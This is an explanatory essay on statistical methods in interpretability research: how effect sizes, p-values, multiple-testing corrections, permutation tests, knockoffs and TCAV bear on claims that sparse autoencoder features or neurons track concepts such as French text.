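# Effect size and statistical significance in judging whether neural features track concepts

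## Features, concepts and why large samples make p-values small

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. Much of this research tries to match parts of a network with concepts that people already have. For example, one internal quantity rises when a language model processes French text, and another rises when it processes computer code. The evidence for a match is usually statistical. Researchers run the network on many inputs, record the internal quantity for each one, and compare these values with labels that mark where the concept occurs.

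Two common ways to summarise the comparison are a significance test and an effect size. The test measures how surprising the association would be if the quantity and the concept were unrelated, while the effect size measures how strong the association is. The choice between them matters little with a hundred inputs, because only a fairly strong association passes the test, but it matters a great deal with a million, because associations far too weak to support any claim about French or code also pass.

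### A feature and a concept as two vectors

A neural network turns its input into successive lists of numbers, its activations. A feature is any single number one can compute from these activations. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) call this a "unit" in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, and their examples include a single neuron, a direction in activation space (a weighted sum of neurons) and a feature of a sparse autoencoder.

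A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, at that time Anthropic's mid-sized language model. Each feature i has its own list of weights w and a constant b, and its activation on an input is

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i),

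where x stands for the language model's activations and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. A second layer then rebuilds x by adding up one fixed direction per feature, each multiplied by that feature's activation. Training penalises both the error of the rebuilt x and the total amount of feature activation, so most features stay at zero most of the time. The largest of the three dictionaries had about 34 million features, and fewer than 300 of them were active on an average token (a word or a piece of a word).

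Consider one such feature and the concept "French text". The example is realistic. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the same sentences in ten languages through Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and ranked SAE features by their mean activation in one language minus their average in the other nine. For most languages, the top feature scored much higher than the rest. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) starts instead from how often each feature fires in each language's corpus. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, had already found single neurons in the Pythia language models that were active on French and nearly inactive on other languages.

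When the model processes n tokens, the feature's activations form a vector a = (a₁, …, aₙ), with one number per token. The concept labels form a second vector c = (c₁, …, cₙ), where cᵢ is 1 if token i belongs to French text and 0 otherwise. Oikarinen and colleagues reviewed 19 studies and found that almost every method of scoring an explanation of a feature computes a function of these two vectors. The methods differ in which function they use, where the labels come from, which dataset they use, and whether each entry represents a token, a pixel or a whole input.

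These last choices can change which concept a feature appears to track. If each entry is an average over a whole sentence, a feature that fires only on French nouns will look much like one that fires on all French words. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this confusion by using the activation on every token. They also found neurons that were nearly perfect detectors of one compound word, such as "prime factors", when the dataset held only that phrase and closely related ones. On a broader corpus, the same neurons fired on a wide variety of unrelated phrases, which no score computed on the narrower dataset could have shown.

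Saying that the feature tracks French means, at the least, that its activation is high on French tokens and low on others. This is close to the standard that Oikarinen and colleagues set for an explanation, which should describe both the inputs that produce high activation and the inputs that do not. Whether a feature meets this standard depends partly on what counts as French. The French neuron in Pythia also fires on French names within non-French text, which is an error under some definitions and not others. Deng and colleagues found that a French noun activates the French features less when a Spanish sentence leads up to it, and someone has to decide whether to label that noun 1 or 0. The claim that a feature tracks French is also only about when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues distinguish this from the claim that the feature influences what the model does, for which they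 require an intervention on the feature.

### Correlation, the null hypothesis and the p-value

The simplest measure of association between the two vectors is Pearson's correlation, r:

r = (1/n) · Σ (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (s_a · s_c),

where ā and c̄ are the means of the vectors and s_a and s_c their standard deviations. Each term is positive when activation and label are both above their means or both below, so r is positive when the feature tends to be more active on French. It runs from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of the variance in activation that a straight-line prediction from the label would account for.

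Six tokens are enough to see it work. Let the text be "the cat sleeps, le chat dort", ignoring the comma, and let the feature's activations be 0, 0, 1, 3, 0 and 4. The labels are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. The correlation comes to 0.63 and its square to 0.39, so the label accounts for 39% of the variance in these six activations. That is a strong association by most standards. It is also an effect size: a measure of strength whose expected value does not grow as the sample does. (Another, Cohen's d, compares the mean activation on the two groups of tokens directly.)

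With only six tokens, the correlation of 0.63 could be an accident. A significance test examines this possibility by assuming the null hypothesis, which here is that activation and label are unrelated and the correlation over all text is exactly zero. Under that assumption, the three French labels were equally likely to fall on any three of the six tokens. There are 20 ways to place them, and 8 of these give a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.63, in either direction. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, so here it is 8/20, or 0.4. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so this one is far from significant.

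*The ASA Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar), which the American Statistical Association approved in January 2016, explains that a p-value is neither the probability that the null hypothesis is true nor a measure of the strength of an effect. According to the statement, any effect, however tiny, can give a small p-value if the sample is large enough, and a large effect can give an unimpressive one if the sample is small. The six tokens are an example of the second case, but the first is the one that causes trouble in interpretability.

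### What a million tokens do to the test

With a million tokens nobody can go through every placement of the labels, and a formula takes over. Under the null hypothesis the quantity

t = r · √((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

follows a known distribution, which for large n is practically the standard normal curve. A value of t beyond about 1.96 in either direction gives p below 0.05.

Suppose that the French feature has a correlation of 0.005 with the French label over n = 1,000,000 tokens. Then r² is 0.000025, so 1 − r² is very close to 1 and the square root is almost exactly 1,000. This makes t about 0.005 × 1,000 = 5, which gives a p-value of about 6 in 10 million. If the assumptions of the test hold, the correlation is almost certainly not zero, but the label accounts for only 0.0025% of the variance in the feature's activation.

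Suppose that 10,000 of the million tokens are French and that the feature either fires or does not fire, firing on 10,000 tokens. If firing had nothing to do with French, about 100 of the firings would fall on French tokens by chance. With a correlation of 0.005, about 150 do. The other 9,850 firings are on text that is not French, and the feature misses 9,850 of the 10,000 French tokens, so it would be misleading to call it a French feature.

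For a fixed correlation, t grows in proportion to √n, so a sample a hundred times as large makes t ten times as large. Unless the true correlation is exactly zero, t will eventually pass any cutoff as the sample grows. For large n, the smallest correlation that counts as significant is close to 1.96/√n.

| Tokens (n) | Smallest r significant at p < 0.05 | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
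| 100 | 0.197 | 3.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.04% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.0004% |

At n = 100, the significance test also roughly filters out weak effects, since effects below about 0.2 don't reach significance. At n = 1,000,000 it no longer does this, because much weaker effects are also significant.

Correlations of exactly zero must be rare in real text. French passages differ from English ones in their accents and apostrophes, their source websites and their topics. A feature that responds even slightly to any of these differences will have some correlation with the French label. The correlation may be tiny, and it may be due to something other than the language, but a large enough sample will make it statistically significant. We can therefore be almost certain that the null hypothesis is false before collecting any data.

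Samples of this size are common in the field. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, lists 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each on its page for one Llama 3.1 feature, or about 3.1 million tokens. With that many tokens, a correlation of 0.0011 is significant. The formula assumes that tokens are independent observations, but neighbouring tokens in a document are not, so the effective sample size is smaller than the raw count.

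Other fields had the same problem when their datasets grew. In information-systems research, internet-based studies often have well over 10,000 observations. *Too Big to Fail*, a commentary on that field, surveyed its large-sample papers and found that many supported their hypotheses using only a low p-value and the sign of a coefficient. The equivalent in interpretability would be to report only that a feature is "significantly more active on French text".

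### Why correcting for many tests does not help

One response is that the cutoff of 0.05 is too lax, because interpretability researchers usually test many features against many concepts. An SAE with 16,384 features and a list of 100 concepts make 1,638,400 pairs, and if every null hypothesis were true, about 82,000 pairs would still pass the cutoff. The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cutoff by the number of tests to keep the chance of any false positive across all of them at 5% or less.

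Here the corrected cutoff is 0.05/1,638,400, or about 3 in 100 million. This is severe for a small sample, because with 100 tokens a correlation would have to reach about 0.52 to pass. With 10,000 tokens, it would have to reach about 0.055. With 1,000,000 tokens, the required t is about 5.5, so the required correlation is only about 0.0055, which corresponds to 0.003% of the variance. The feature with r = 0.005 now narrowly fails, but it would pass with about 230,000 more tokens if its correlation stayed the same.

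The correction has so little effect because the required t rises very slowly with the number of tests. Going from one test to 1.6 million raises it from 1.96 to about 5.5, less than a factor of three. Testing 34 million features against the same 100 concepts would take over three billion tests, but a correlation of just under 0.007 would still be significant at a million tokens. Procedures that control the share of false discoveries, rather than the chance of making any, are more lenient than Bonferroni.

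More fundamentally, corrections for multiple testing protect against associations that arise by chance in the sample, but the correlation of 0.005 in the example is a real property of the feature and the text. It would very likely appear again in a fresh million tokens. It is too small to justify the name "French feature", and adjusting the p-value does not change that.

Some researchers set a cutoff on the correlation itself. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) used an SAE to break down how the hidden neurons of an image classifier contribute to its output. They correlated each of the resulting components with a yes-or-no label for each of 1,000 image classes, over 50,000 images, and counted the components whose correlation with some class exceeded 0.2. At that sample size, a correlation above about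 0.009 would be significant in a single test. A correlation of 0.2 gives a t of about 46, so a single-test significance threshold would not have excluded any of the components they counted. A correlation of 0.2 still leaves 96% of the variance unexplained, and whether that is good enough can't be determined from t.

One response to these problems is to keep the significance test but use a realistic count of independent observations and a null hypothesis that could be true. Another is to judge features by effect size. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) reports Cohen's d when comparing SAEs with other methods, because every p-value was below 0.001 and large samples make p-values a poor guide to practical importance. A third is to require evidence beyond association. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) selects features that separate reasoning text from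 other text with medium to large effect sizes, but treats them only as candidates for further tests designed to prove the label wrong.

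## The case for significance tests

The French feature with a correlation of 0.005 was a single feature measured over a million tokens. Researchers looking for the feature that tracks a concept are often in the opposite position, with thousands of features and a few hundred labelled texts. They score every feature and examine the ones that score highest. Some feature will come first even if none in the dictionary has anything to do with the concept. The main reason to use a significance test is that a search over thousands of features will turn up associations by chance, and an effect size alone can't show whether the top feature's association is one of them.

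### Searching thousands of features in a small sample

Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features, all unrelated to the concept, and researchers have one activation per feature for each of 1,000 labelled texts. The correlation between any single feature and the concept will usually lie within about 0.06 of zero. If the data are normal, r² for one unrelated feature across n texts follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (n − 2)/2, which makes large values unlikely. But *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) points out that the largest correlation among many such variables grows with the number searched and can get close to 1 if the sample size stays the same.

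*Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) derives the distribution of the largest correlation between a concept and any of many features unrelated to it. If the features are also unrelated to one another, then for a large number of examples n, the best feature's n·r² behaves like the largest of 16,384 squared draws from a standard normal distribution, one per feature. The largest draw is typically about 4.1 in absolute value, so with 1,000 examples the best correlation is about 4.1/√1,000, or 0.13.

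| Texts (n) | Typical best correlation among 16,384 unrelated features | Value that 5% of searches exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.041 | 0.047 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0041 | 0.0047 |

A correlation of 0.13 found by a search of this kind is therefore no evidence that the feature tracks the concept, although the same correlation for a single feature chosen in advance would have a p-value of about 0.00004.

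The problem is worse for rare concepts, because the normal approximation fails. Suppose the concept is present in 5 of the 1,000 texts and each feature fires on 5 texts at random. A feature that fires on two of the concept's texts has a correlation of about 0.40 with the concept. The chance of this is about 1 in 5,000 for any one feature, so a search of the whole dictionary should find about three such features. All three would pass Melander and colleagues' cutoff of 0.2, which was far stricter than a significance test on their 50,000 images. Much the same problem can arise in a corpus of a million tokens if every token with the concept comes from the same five documents.

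The search also exaggerates the strength of features that do have some relation to the concept. A feature reaches the top of the list partly because its true correlation is high and partly because chance pushed the estimate up in this sample. Choosing the feature on half of the texts and measuring its correlation on the other half removes this exaggeration without any p-value, but the new estimate is still subject to chance. With 500 held-out texts, an unrelated feature will show a correlation above 0.09 or below -0.09 about one time in twenty, so researchers who find 0.08 need some way to say that it might be due to chance.

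Combining features raises the chance level further. Fan and colleagues illustrate this with gene-expression data from 90 people. They predicted the expression of one gene using 25 measurements that a standard selection method had picked from 47,292 others, and the fitted values had a correlation of 0.92 with the real ones. This is a very large effect size, but they argue that it has to be compared with the best correlation that 25 measurements, picked from 47,292, could reach in 90 people if none were related to the gene. Interpretability researchers need the same comparison when they pick the best few features out of thousands and report how well those features jointly predict a concept.

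### Permutation tests and the false discovery rate

A permutation test estimates the chance level from the data. Researchers first compute the correlation of every feature with the labels. Then they shuffle the labels among the texts, which breaks any link between features and concept, recompute all 16,384 correlations and keep the largest in absolute value. They repeat this, say, 999 times. The cutoff is the 95th percentile of the 999 maxima, and every feature whose real correlation exceeds it in absolute value counts as significant. If no feature is related to the concept, the probability that any passes is about 5%. The six-token example used the same method, but with all 20 placements of the labels instead of random shuffles and a single correlation instead of the maximum.

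The shuffle procedure has two advantages over the Bonferroni correction. First, each text keeps its full set of activations during the shuffle, so features that usually fire together still do. If a hundred features are near copies of one another, the Bonferroni correction adjusts for a hundred tests, whereas the maximum score in the shuffled data is little higher than it would be for one feature. Fan and colleagues use a bootstrap for the same purpose because the distribution of the maximum depends on how the variables correlate, although this dependence was weak in their simulations. Second, the procedure works for any score, including Cohen's d, so researchers can keep the effect size they prefer and use the shuffles to learn which values chance could produce.

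Setting a cutoff from shuffled maxima needs some care when features differ in how often they fire. In the rare-concept example, features that fire on a handful of texts would produce shuffled maxima of around 0.40. That cutoff would also apply to frequently active features, for which even 0.2 would be remarkable. The usual solution is to convert each score to a p-value for that feature first, then record the smallest p-value in each shuffle.

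Keeping the chance of any false positive at 5% is a strict standard for a search meant to produce candidates. A researcher with 200 candidate features may not mind if 20 of them are false positives. The false discovery rate, or FDR, is the expected share of false positives among the features selected, and the procedure that Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995 keeps it at or below a chosen level q. The procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k·q/m, and selects the features with the k smallest p-values.

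With ten features and q = 0.1, the calculation might look like this:

| Rank k | p-value | Limit k × 0.1/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.210 | 0.05 |

The other five p-values all exceed their limits. The largest rank with a p-value within its limit is 4, so the procedure selects the four features with the smallest p-values, including the one at rank 3, which exceeded its own limit. The Bonferroni correction at the same level would use a limit of 0.01 for every feature and select only one.

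If all m features were unrelated to the concept, about m·c of them would pass a p-value cutoff of c. So when k features pass, the share that passed by chance should be at most about m·c/k. The procedure uses the largest cutoff that keeps this estimate at or below q. For 16,384 features with 200 selected at q = 0.1, the cutoff is about 0.0012. At n = 1,000, a feature then needs a correlation of 0.10 to pass, compared with about 0.15 for Bonferroni at the 5% level. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related in a certain sense. It applies to the average over repetitions of the whole study, so any particular list of 200 may contain more than 20 features that passed by chance.

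These corrections matter for small samples. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), for example, some activations of a network with random weights correlate with sentiment at p < 0.05 over 300 sentences, but the correlations are probably too weak to survive either correction.

### Tokens from the same document

The formula for t in the French example assumed a million independent observations, but tokens from the same document are not independent, because a document about football will probably stay on that topic. Part of the excessive significance at large n therefore comes from using the wrong n, and a defender of significance tests can fairly call this a misuse of the test.

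How much the dependence matters follows from a short calculation. After subtracting the means, the numerator of r is a sum of products, one per token, of activation and label. Take the variance of one product as the unit. If the tokens were independent, the products from a document of m tokens would contribute a variance of m. But suppose that any two activations in the same document have correlation ρx, and any two labels ρy. When feature and concept are unrelated to each other, two products from the same document have a covariance of ρx·ρy. The document contains m(m − 1) ordered pairs of tokens, so its contribution becomes m + m(m − 1)·ρx·ρy. The variance of r is therefore larger than the usual formula implies by a factor of about

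1 + (m − 1)·ρx·ρy,

and dividing n by this factor gives the effective sample size.

If the million tokens come from 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and both correlations are 0.1, the factor is 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11, and the effective sample size is about 91,000. The correlation of 0.005 then gives t = 0.005 × √91,000, or about 1.5 instead of 5. The p-value rises from 6 in 10 million to about 0.13, so the result is no longer significant.

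The two values of 0.1 are assumptions, and they are much too low for some concepts. For example, a document in French is usually in French throughout, so ρy is close to 1.

| ρx (activation) | ρy (label) | Effective n | t for r = 0.005 | Smallest significant r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1,000,000 | 5.0 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 91,000 | 1.5 | 0.0065 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9,900 | 0.5 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.062 |

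If either the activations or the labels are independent from token to token, the factor is 1 and the ordinary test is correct. *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (2020) gives the same result for time series. Longer documents are also a poor substitute for more documents. By the same formula, with 1,000 documents and both correlations at 0.1, the effective sample size cannot exceed 100,000, however long the documents are.

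Statisticians have long known that dependent observations can carry less information than the same number of independent ones. *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance* (2024) traces the idea of an effective sample size to Bartlett in 1935 and the version for a correlation between two series to Quenouille in 1947. Climate researchers use it routinely because one month's weather resembles the next month's. In *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022), 480 monthly observations are equivalent to about 50 independent ones under one pattern of dependence and about 25 under another.

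The closest example to interpretability comes from research on conversations with language models. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, correlated 66 measurements of individual turns, such as how far the text's embedding moves from one turn to the next, with labels for manipulative replies. The data were 202 conversations with 11,639 pairs of turns. When every turn was treated as independent, 81 associations between a measurement and a label passed the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, but only 47 survived a correction for dependence, a drop of 42%. Schessl also surveyed about 30 published papers with turn-level statistics and found that 26 made no such correction.

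The correction consists of two tests, and a finding must pass both. The first replaces the sample size n with n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between a measurement's values on neighbouring turns. With 200 turns, ρ = 0.8 and r = 0.15, the effective sample size is about 22, and the p-value rises from 0.034 to 0.51. The second is a bootstrap that draws whole conversations at random with replacement, pools their turns and recomputes r, repeating this 2,000 times. Its p-value is twice the share of these correlations that are zero or have the less common sign.

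The formula probably corrects too much in some cases, because it leaves out how the labels depend on each other. If the labels of neighbouring turns in the example had a correlation of 0.5, the standard formula would replace ρ with 0.8 × 0.5 and give an effective sample size of about 86. Some of the 34 associations that failed may therefore be real. However, 57% of the associations that survived both corrections in an exploratory sample also appeared in 50 held-out conversations, compared with 30% of those that had passed only the uncorrected test. This supports the correction, although associations with smaller p-values would replicate more often anyway, and all the conversations came from five users.

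Schessl also found that smoothing one measurement over neighbouring turns raised its correlation with the label from 0.08 to 0.16 but reduced its effective sample size from 10,394 to 2,033. Averaging a feature's activation over a window of tokens should likewise give a larger effect size based on fewer independent observations than there are tokens.

A permutation test is unreliable if it shuffles individual tokens, because this destroys the dependence between tokens that the test needs to reproduce. Researchers can instead shuffle labels between documents when a label, such as "French", applies to a whole document. If the label changes within documents, they can exchange entire label sequences between documents of equal length. Recording the maximum test statistic across all features in each shuffle accounts for both the search across features and the dependence between tokens.

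### Knockoffs for sparse autoencoder features

Correlated features pose another problem for a search. If one feature responds to negative adjectives, any feature that tends to fire in the same reviews will also correlate with negative sentiment. Testing each feature separately will select them all. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied model-X knockoffs, a statistical method that tests whether a feature carries information about the label that the other features do not, while controlling the FDR.

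A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. It has the same mean and variance as the original and the same correlations with all the other features, and researchers generate it without using the labels, so it can't add any information about the concept. More exactly, exchanging any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. Enkhbayar generates them with the formula for normally distributed data,

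X̃ = X(I − Σ⁻¹S) + noise,

where X holds the centred activations, Σ is their covariance matrix and S is a diagonal matrix that determines how much each copy differs from its original. The noise is normal, with a covariance that gives X̃ the same covariance as X.

The method then fits one classifier to the originals and the knockoffs together. Each feature j receives the score W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|, the size of its own coefficient minus that of its knockoff. If a feature adds nothing, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, so W_j is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of scores below −τ therefore estimates how many useless features have scores above τ. The method takes the lowest τ at which the number of scores below −τ, plus one, divided by the number above τ, is at most q.

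Enkhbayar used Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, and an SAE with 32,768 features on its fourth layer. The task was to classify 4,096 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The method needs more sentences than features to estimate the covariance matrix reliably, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation. At q = 0.1, the threshold τ was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 passed. The rule for τ implies that at most 11 features scored below −0.158.

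If the guarantee holds, no more than about 13 of the 129 should be false discoveries on average. But the guarantee requires the knockoffs to have the right joint distribution, and SAE activations are not normally distributed. They are never negative and are often exactly zero, whereas knockoffs with normal noise take negative values and are almost never exactly zero. A classifier could treat the two differently even when neither is related to sentiment, and positive and negative scores would then no longer be balanced. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the normal distribution is a stand-in, but does not test the error rate on data where the answer is known.

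The paper also concludes that about 75% of the examined features are noise or spurious correlations, but that does not follow. A feature can fail the test because the sample is too small to detect its contribution, or because another feature carries the same information. If two identical features both tracked negative reviews perfectly, neither would add information beyond the other, so the method's null hypothesis would be true of both.

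Passing the selection doesn't imply a large effect either. The study gives no correlation or other standard effect size for any individual feature with sentiment. Its Cohen's d of 1.79 compares the W scores of selected and rejected features, and a large gap was almost inevitable because the selection separated high scores from low ones. The reported accuracy of 77.4% is for a classifier that uses many features together, measured on the sentences it was trained on. With enough sentences, the method would select a feature that improved the prediction only slightly, as any consistent test would.

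### TCAV and the number of runs

Significance tests came into concept-based interpretability before anyone trained SAEs on language models. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, mainly for image classifiers. Users supply example images of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer, and the direction at right angles to its boundary becomes the concept activation vector, or CAV. The TCAV score for a class such as "zebra" is the share of zebra images for which a small step in this direction would increase the network's zebra output. (This measures the output's sensitivity to a direction, which is different from a correlation with a label.)

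Any collection of images yields a CAV, even if the images have nothing in common. To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a new random set each time, and run a two-sided t-test of whether the mean score differs from 0.5. They also halve the significance cutoff as a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses. A concept with erratic scores fails this test, which makes it a real improvement on reporting a single score.

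However, the sample size in the test is the number of training runs, which the researchers choose. Suppose the score averages 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs. With 30 runs, t is about 1.1, which is not significant. With 500 runs, t is about 4.5, for a p-value of around 1 in 100,000, even though the network, the images and the importance of stripes to the zebra output are the same.

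Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, ask how many runs are enough. They show that the variance of the average score over s independent runs falls in proportion to 1/s. Using more random images in each run makes the CAV itself more stable, but it often fails to stabilise the score, because the sensitivity of some class images is so close to zero that its sign keeps changing. For a fixed number of random images, they therefore recommend several runs of modest size over one large run. That is good advice for estimating the score precisely, but adding runs also lets anyone with enough computing time make almost any departure from 0.5 significant on the t-test.

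The runs also share the same concept images. Kim and colleagues describe experiments with only 30 images per concept, and adding runs cannot show whether 30 different pictures of stripes would have given a different result. As with tokens from one document, the 500 observations depend on a single small sample.

Later work applies the test more carefully and adds other checks. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) train 30 CAVs per concept and compare their scores with those of CAVs trained on pairs of random image sets. They use Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, with a cutoff of p < 0.01. With this comparison, they don't have to assume that a meaningless CAV scores 0.5 on average, though the random CAVs in their experiments usually scored close to 0.5. They also focus on CAVs whose classifier recognises the concept in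 at least 90% of test cases, which in effect sets a minimum effect size.

Nicolson and colleagues mainly recommend checks for errors that a small p-value can't reveal. They advise researchers to compute CAVs in several layers, because results for the same concept can differ between layers, and to compare the CAVs of related concepts, because a vector for "striped" may also represent "red". They also advise checking whether a CAV depends on where in the image the concept appears. When they applied these checks to a network for diagnosing skin cancer, they found concepts so entangled that the TCAV scores had no clear interpretation.

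### What rejecting zero leaves open

Correcting for the search and for dependence answers the objection that significance tests find too much because researchers misuse them. It does not answer the objection to the hypothesis being tested. In the example with 1,000 documents, a correlation of 0.005 had a corrected t of 1.5. With 100,000 documents of the same kind, the same correlation would have a corrected t of 15. When observations are counted correctly, trivial associations need more data to become significant, but they still do with enough data.

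FDR control, like the Bonferroni correction, limits chance findings but does not rule out weak associations. The ranking of the selected features does not establish which matter most, either. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) selected SAE features with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and then switched some of them off. In one example, the model Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the top-ranked of 39 selected features hardly changed this probability, but switching off the 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing their results, so it shows only that a lower-ranked feature can have a larger effect than the top-ranked one.

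A significance test can use a null hypothesis other than zero correlation, for instance that the correlation is no greater than 0.2. A large sample would then no longer make trivial associations statistically significant. But choosing the 0.2 threshold requires a judgement about effect size.

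## The case for effect sizes

Critics of significance testing think researchers should first ask how strong an association is. They made this argument in psychology decades before SAEs existed, because psychologists already had samples in which nearly every association was statistically significant.

### Everything correlates with everything

The psychologist Paul Meehl used the term "crud factor" for the tendency in the social sciences for everything to correlate to some extent with everything else. In *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, Meehl (1990) describes how he and David Lykken analyzed a questionnaire answered by 57,000 high-school seniors in Minnesota. They paired 15 variables, such as birth order, religion and father's occupation, in all 105 possible ways, and every association was statistically significant. For instance, students without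 siblings were nearly twice as likely to be Presbyterian as Baptist.

Meehl stresses that these associations are stable facts about the students, not false positives. They arise because every trait has many causes, and those causes correlate. Similarly, topic, format and source affect both a language model's activations and the labels on its text.

He then calculates how often a worthless theory would pass a test. Suppose the typical correlation between two variables in a field is 0.30, and researchers match theories to pairs of variables at random and guess the direction of each association. With 37 people in each of two groups, a typical number in the journals he looked through, the test detects the association about 64% of the time. The predicted direction is right in half of these cases, so a worthless theory passes about one time in three. In a very large sample, it would pass half the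 time. Likewise, if someone gave SAE features concept names at random and claimed that each feature was more active on its concept, about half of the claims would pass a test with enough tokens, provided that positive and negative correlations were equally common.

Meehl points out that a theory predicting only "some difference" becomes easier to confirm as the sample grows, whereas in physics a theory predicts a number, and a larger sample makes the prediction harder to satisfy. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978), he recommended estimating numerical values in several ways and checking that they agree. For the French feature, a researcher could predict a correlation of at least 0.5 on a given corpus, with similar values whether the labels come from human readers or language-identification software.

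Judging by size still does not remove the crud factor. Meehl put the typical correlation between the scales of one personality test at 0.35 to 0.40, although some of the scales describe nearly opposite conditions. Other estimates are lower. According to *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks*, some psychometricians treat correlations of 0.10 to 0.30 as inconsequential. In *Published correlational effect sizes in social and developmental psychology*, the middle 95% of non-significant correlations lay between 0 and 0.21 in absolute value. That range is a poor estimate of the crud factor because it includes sampling error and leaves out every correlation large enough to be significant.

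Orben and Lakens (2020), in *Crud (Re)Defined*, object that psychologists use the crud factor to dismiss results they don't want, without understanding what it is or whether anyone can estimate it. Interpretability researchers can estimate it more easily because they can correlate a feature with hundreds of arbitrary concepts and see how large a correlation is typical.

### From p-values to estimates

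The psychologist Jacob Cohen supplied much of the vocabulary for discussing effect sizes. His *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences* (1988) treats effect size as the degree to which the null hypothesis is false. Significance depends on both effect size and sample size, so a p-value alone can't distinguish a large effect from a large sample.

In "The Earth Is Round (p < .05)" (1994), Cohen wrote that researchers want to know how probable a hypothesis is given the data, but a p-value doesn't give that probability. He advised them to report effect sizes with confidence intervals. Rejecting a correlation of zero does establish the sign of an association, which is a common reply to this criticism. But the sign is weak evidence that a feature's name is right, because random names would often predict the correct sign too.

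Cohen also preferred raw units to standardised ones when the raw units are meaningful, because r and d depend on how much the sample varies. SAE activations have no meaningful units, because multiplying a feature's input weights and constant by ten and dividing its output direction by ten leaves the SAE's reconstruction unchanged. Researchers therefore need a standardised measure, and its value will depend on the corpus.

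The American Statistical Association's 2016 statement warns against basing a scientific conclusion only on whether a p-value passes a cutoff. It lists confidence intervals among the methods that address the size of an effect more directly, but notes that these methods need further assumptions. In 2021, a task force convened by the association's president defended significance tests, arguing that they make conclusions more rigorous when researchers apply and interpret them properly. The two positions are compatible, since neither equates a small p-value with a strong association.

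Lin, Lucas and Shmueli (2013) applied the argument to very large samples in *Too Big to Fail*, using more than 300,000 camera sales on eBay as their example. Among other things, they suggest analysing subsamples of increasing size and plotting both the coefficient and its p-value, which shows the coefficient stabilising while the p-value keeps falling. If the French feature's correlation stayed at 0.005, its p-value would be about 0.6 with 10,000 independent tokens, 0.11 with 100,000 and 0.0000006 with a million.

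*Too Small to Succeed* (Aguirre-Urreta, Rönkkö and McIntosh, 2024) examines a problem with p-values in small samples. With 100 texts, a correlation estimate is significant only if it is above about 0.2. If a feature's true correlation with a concept is 0.1, a researcher who reports only significant results will report roughly twice the true value or more. Effect sizes that are reported only when significant are therefore biased estimates of strength.

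Others reply that small effects can matter. *Recalibrating expectations about effect size* cites an argument by Funder and Ozer that even a correlation of 0.05 can accumulate over time. Small effects can also accumulate over the tokens of a document. If half the tokens are French, a correlation of 0.05 means that the feature's average activation is a tenth of a standard deviation higher on French tokens than on others. Averaged over 1,000 independent tokens, the gap between French and other documents would grow to 3.2 standard deviations of the document averages, enough to tell them apart almost perfectly. But if activations within a document have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, the gap is only about 0.3 standard deviations. Even if the tokens were independent, the feature would help classify documents but would not be a French feature at the level of tokens.

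### Pearson, Spearman and Cohen's d

When one variable is a yes-or-no label, statisticians call Pearson's r the point-biserial correlation. It is the same coefficient, but one can write it as

r = (m₁ − m₀) · √(p(1 − p)) / s_a,

where m₁ and m₀ are the mean activations with and without the concept, p is the concept's prevalence (the share of inputs on which it is present) and s_a is the standard deviation of all activations. In the six-token example, m₁ is 2.33, m₀ is 0.33 and s_a is 1.60, which again gives r = 0.63.

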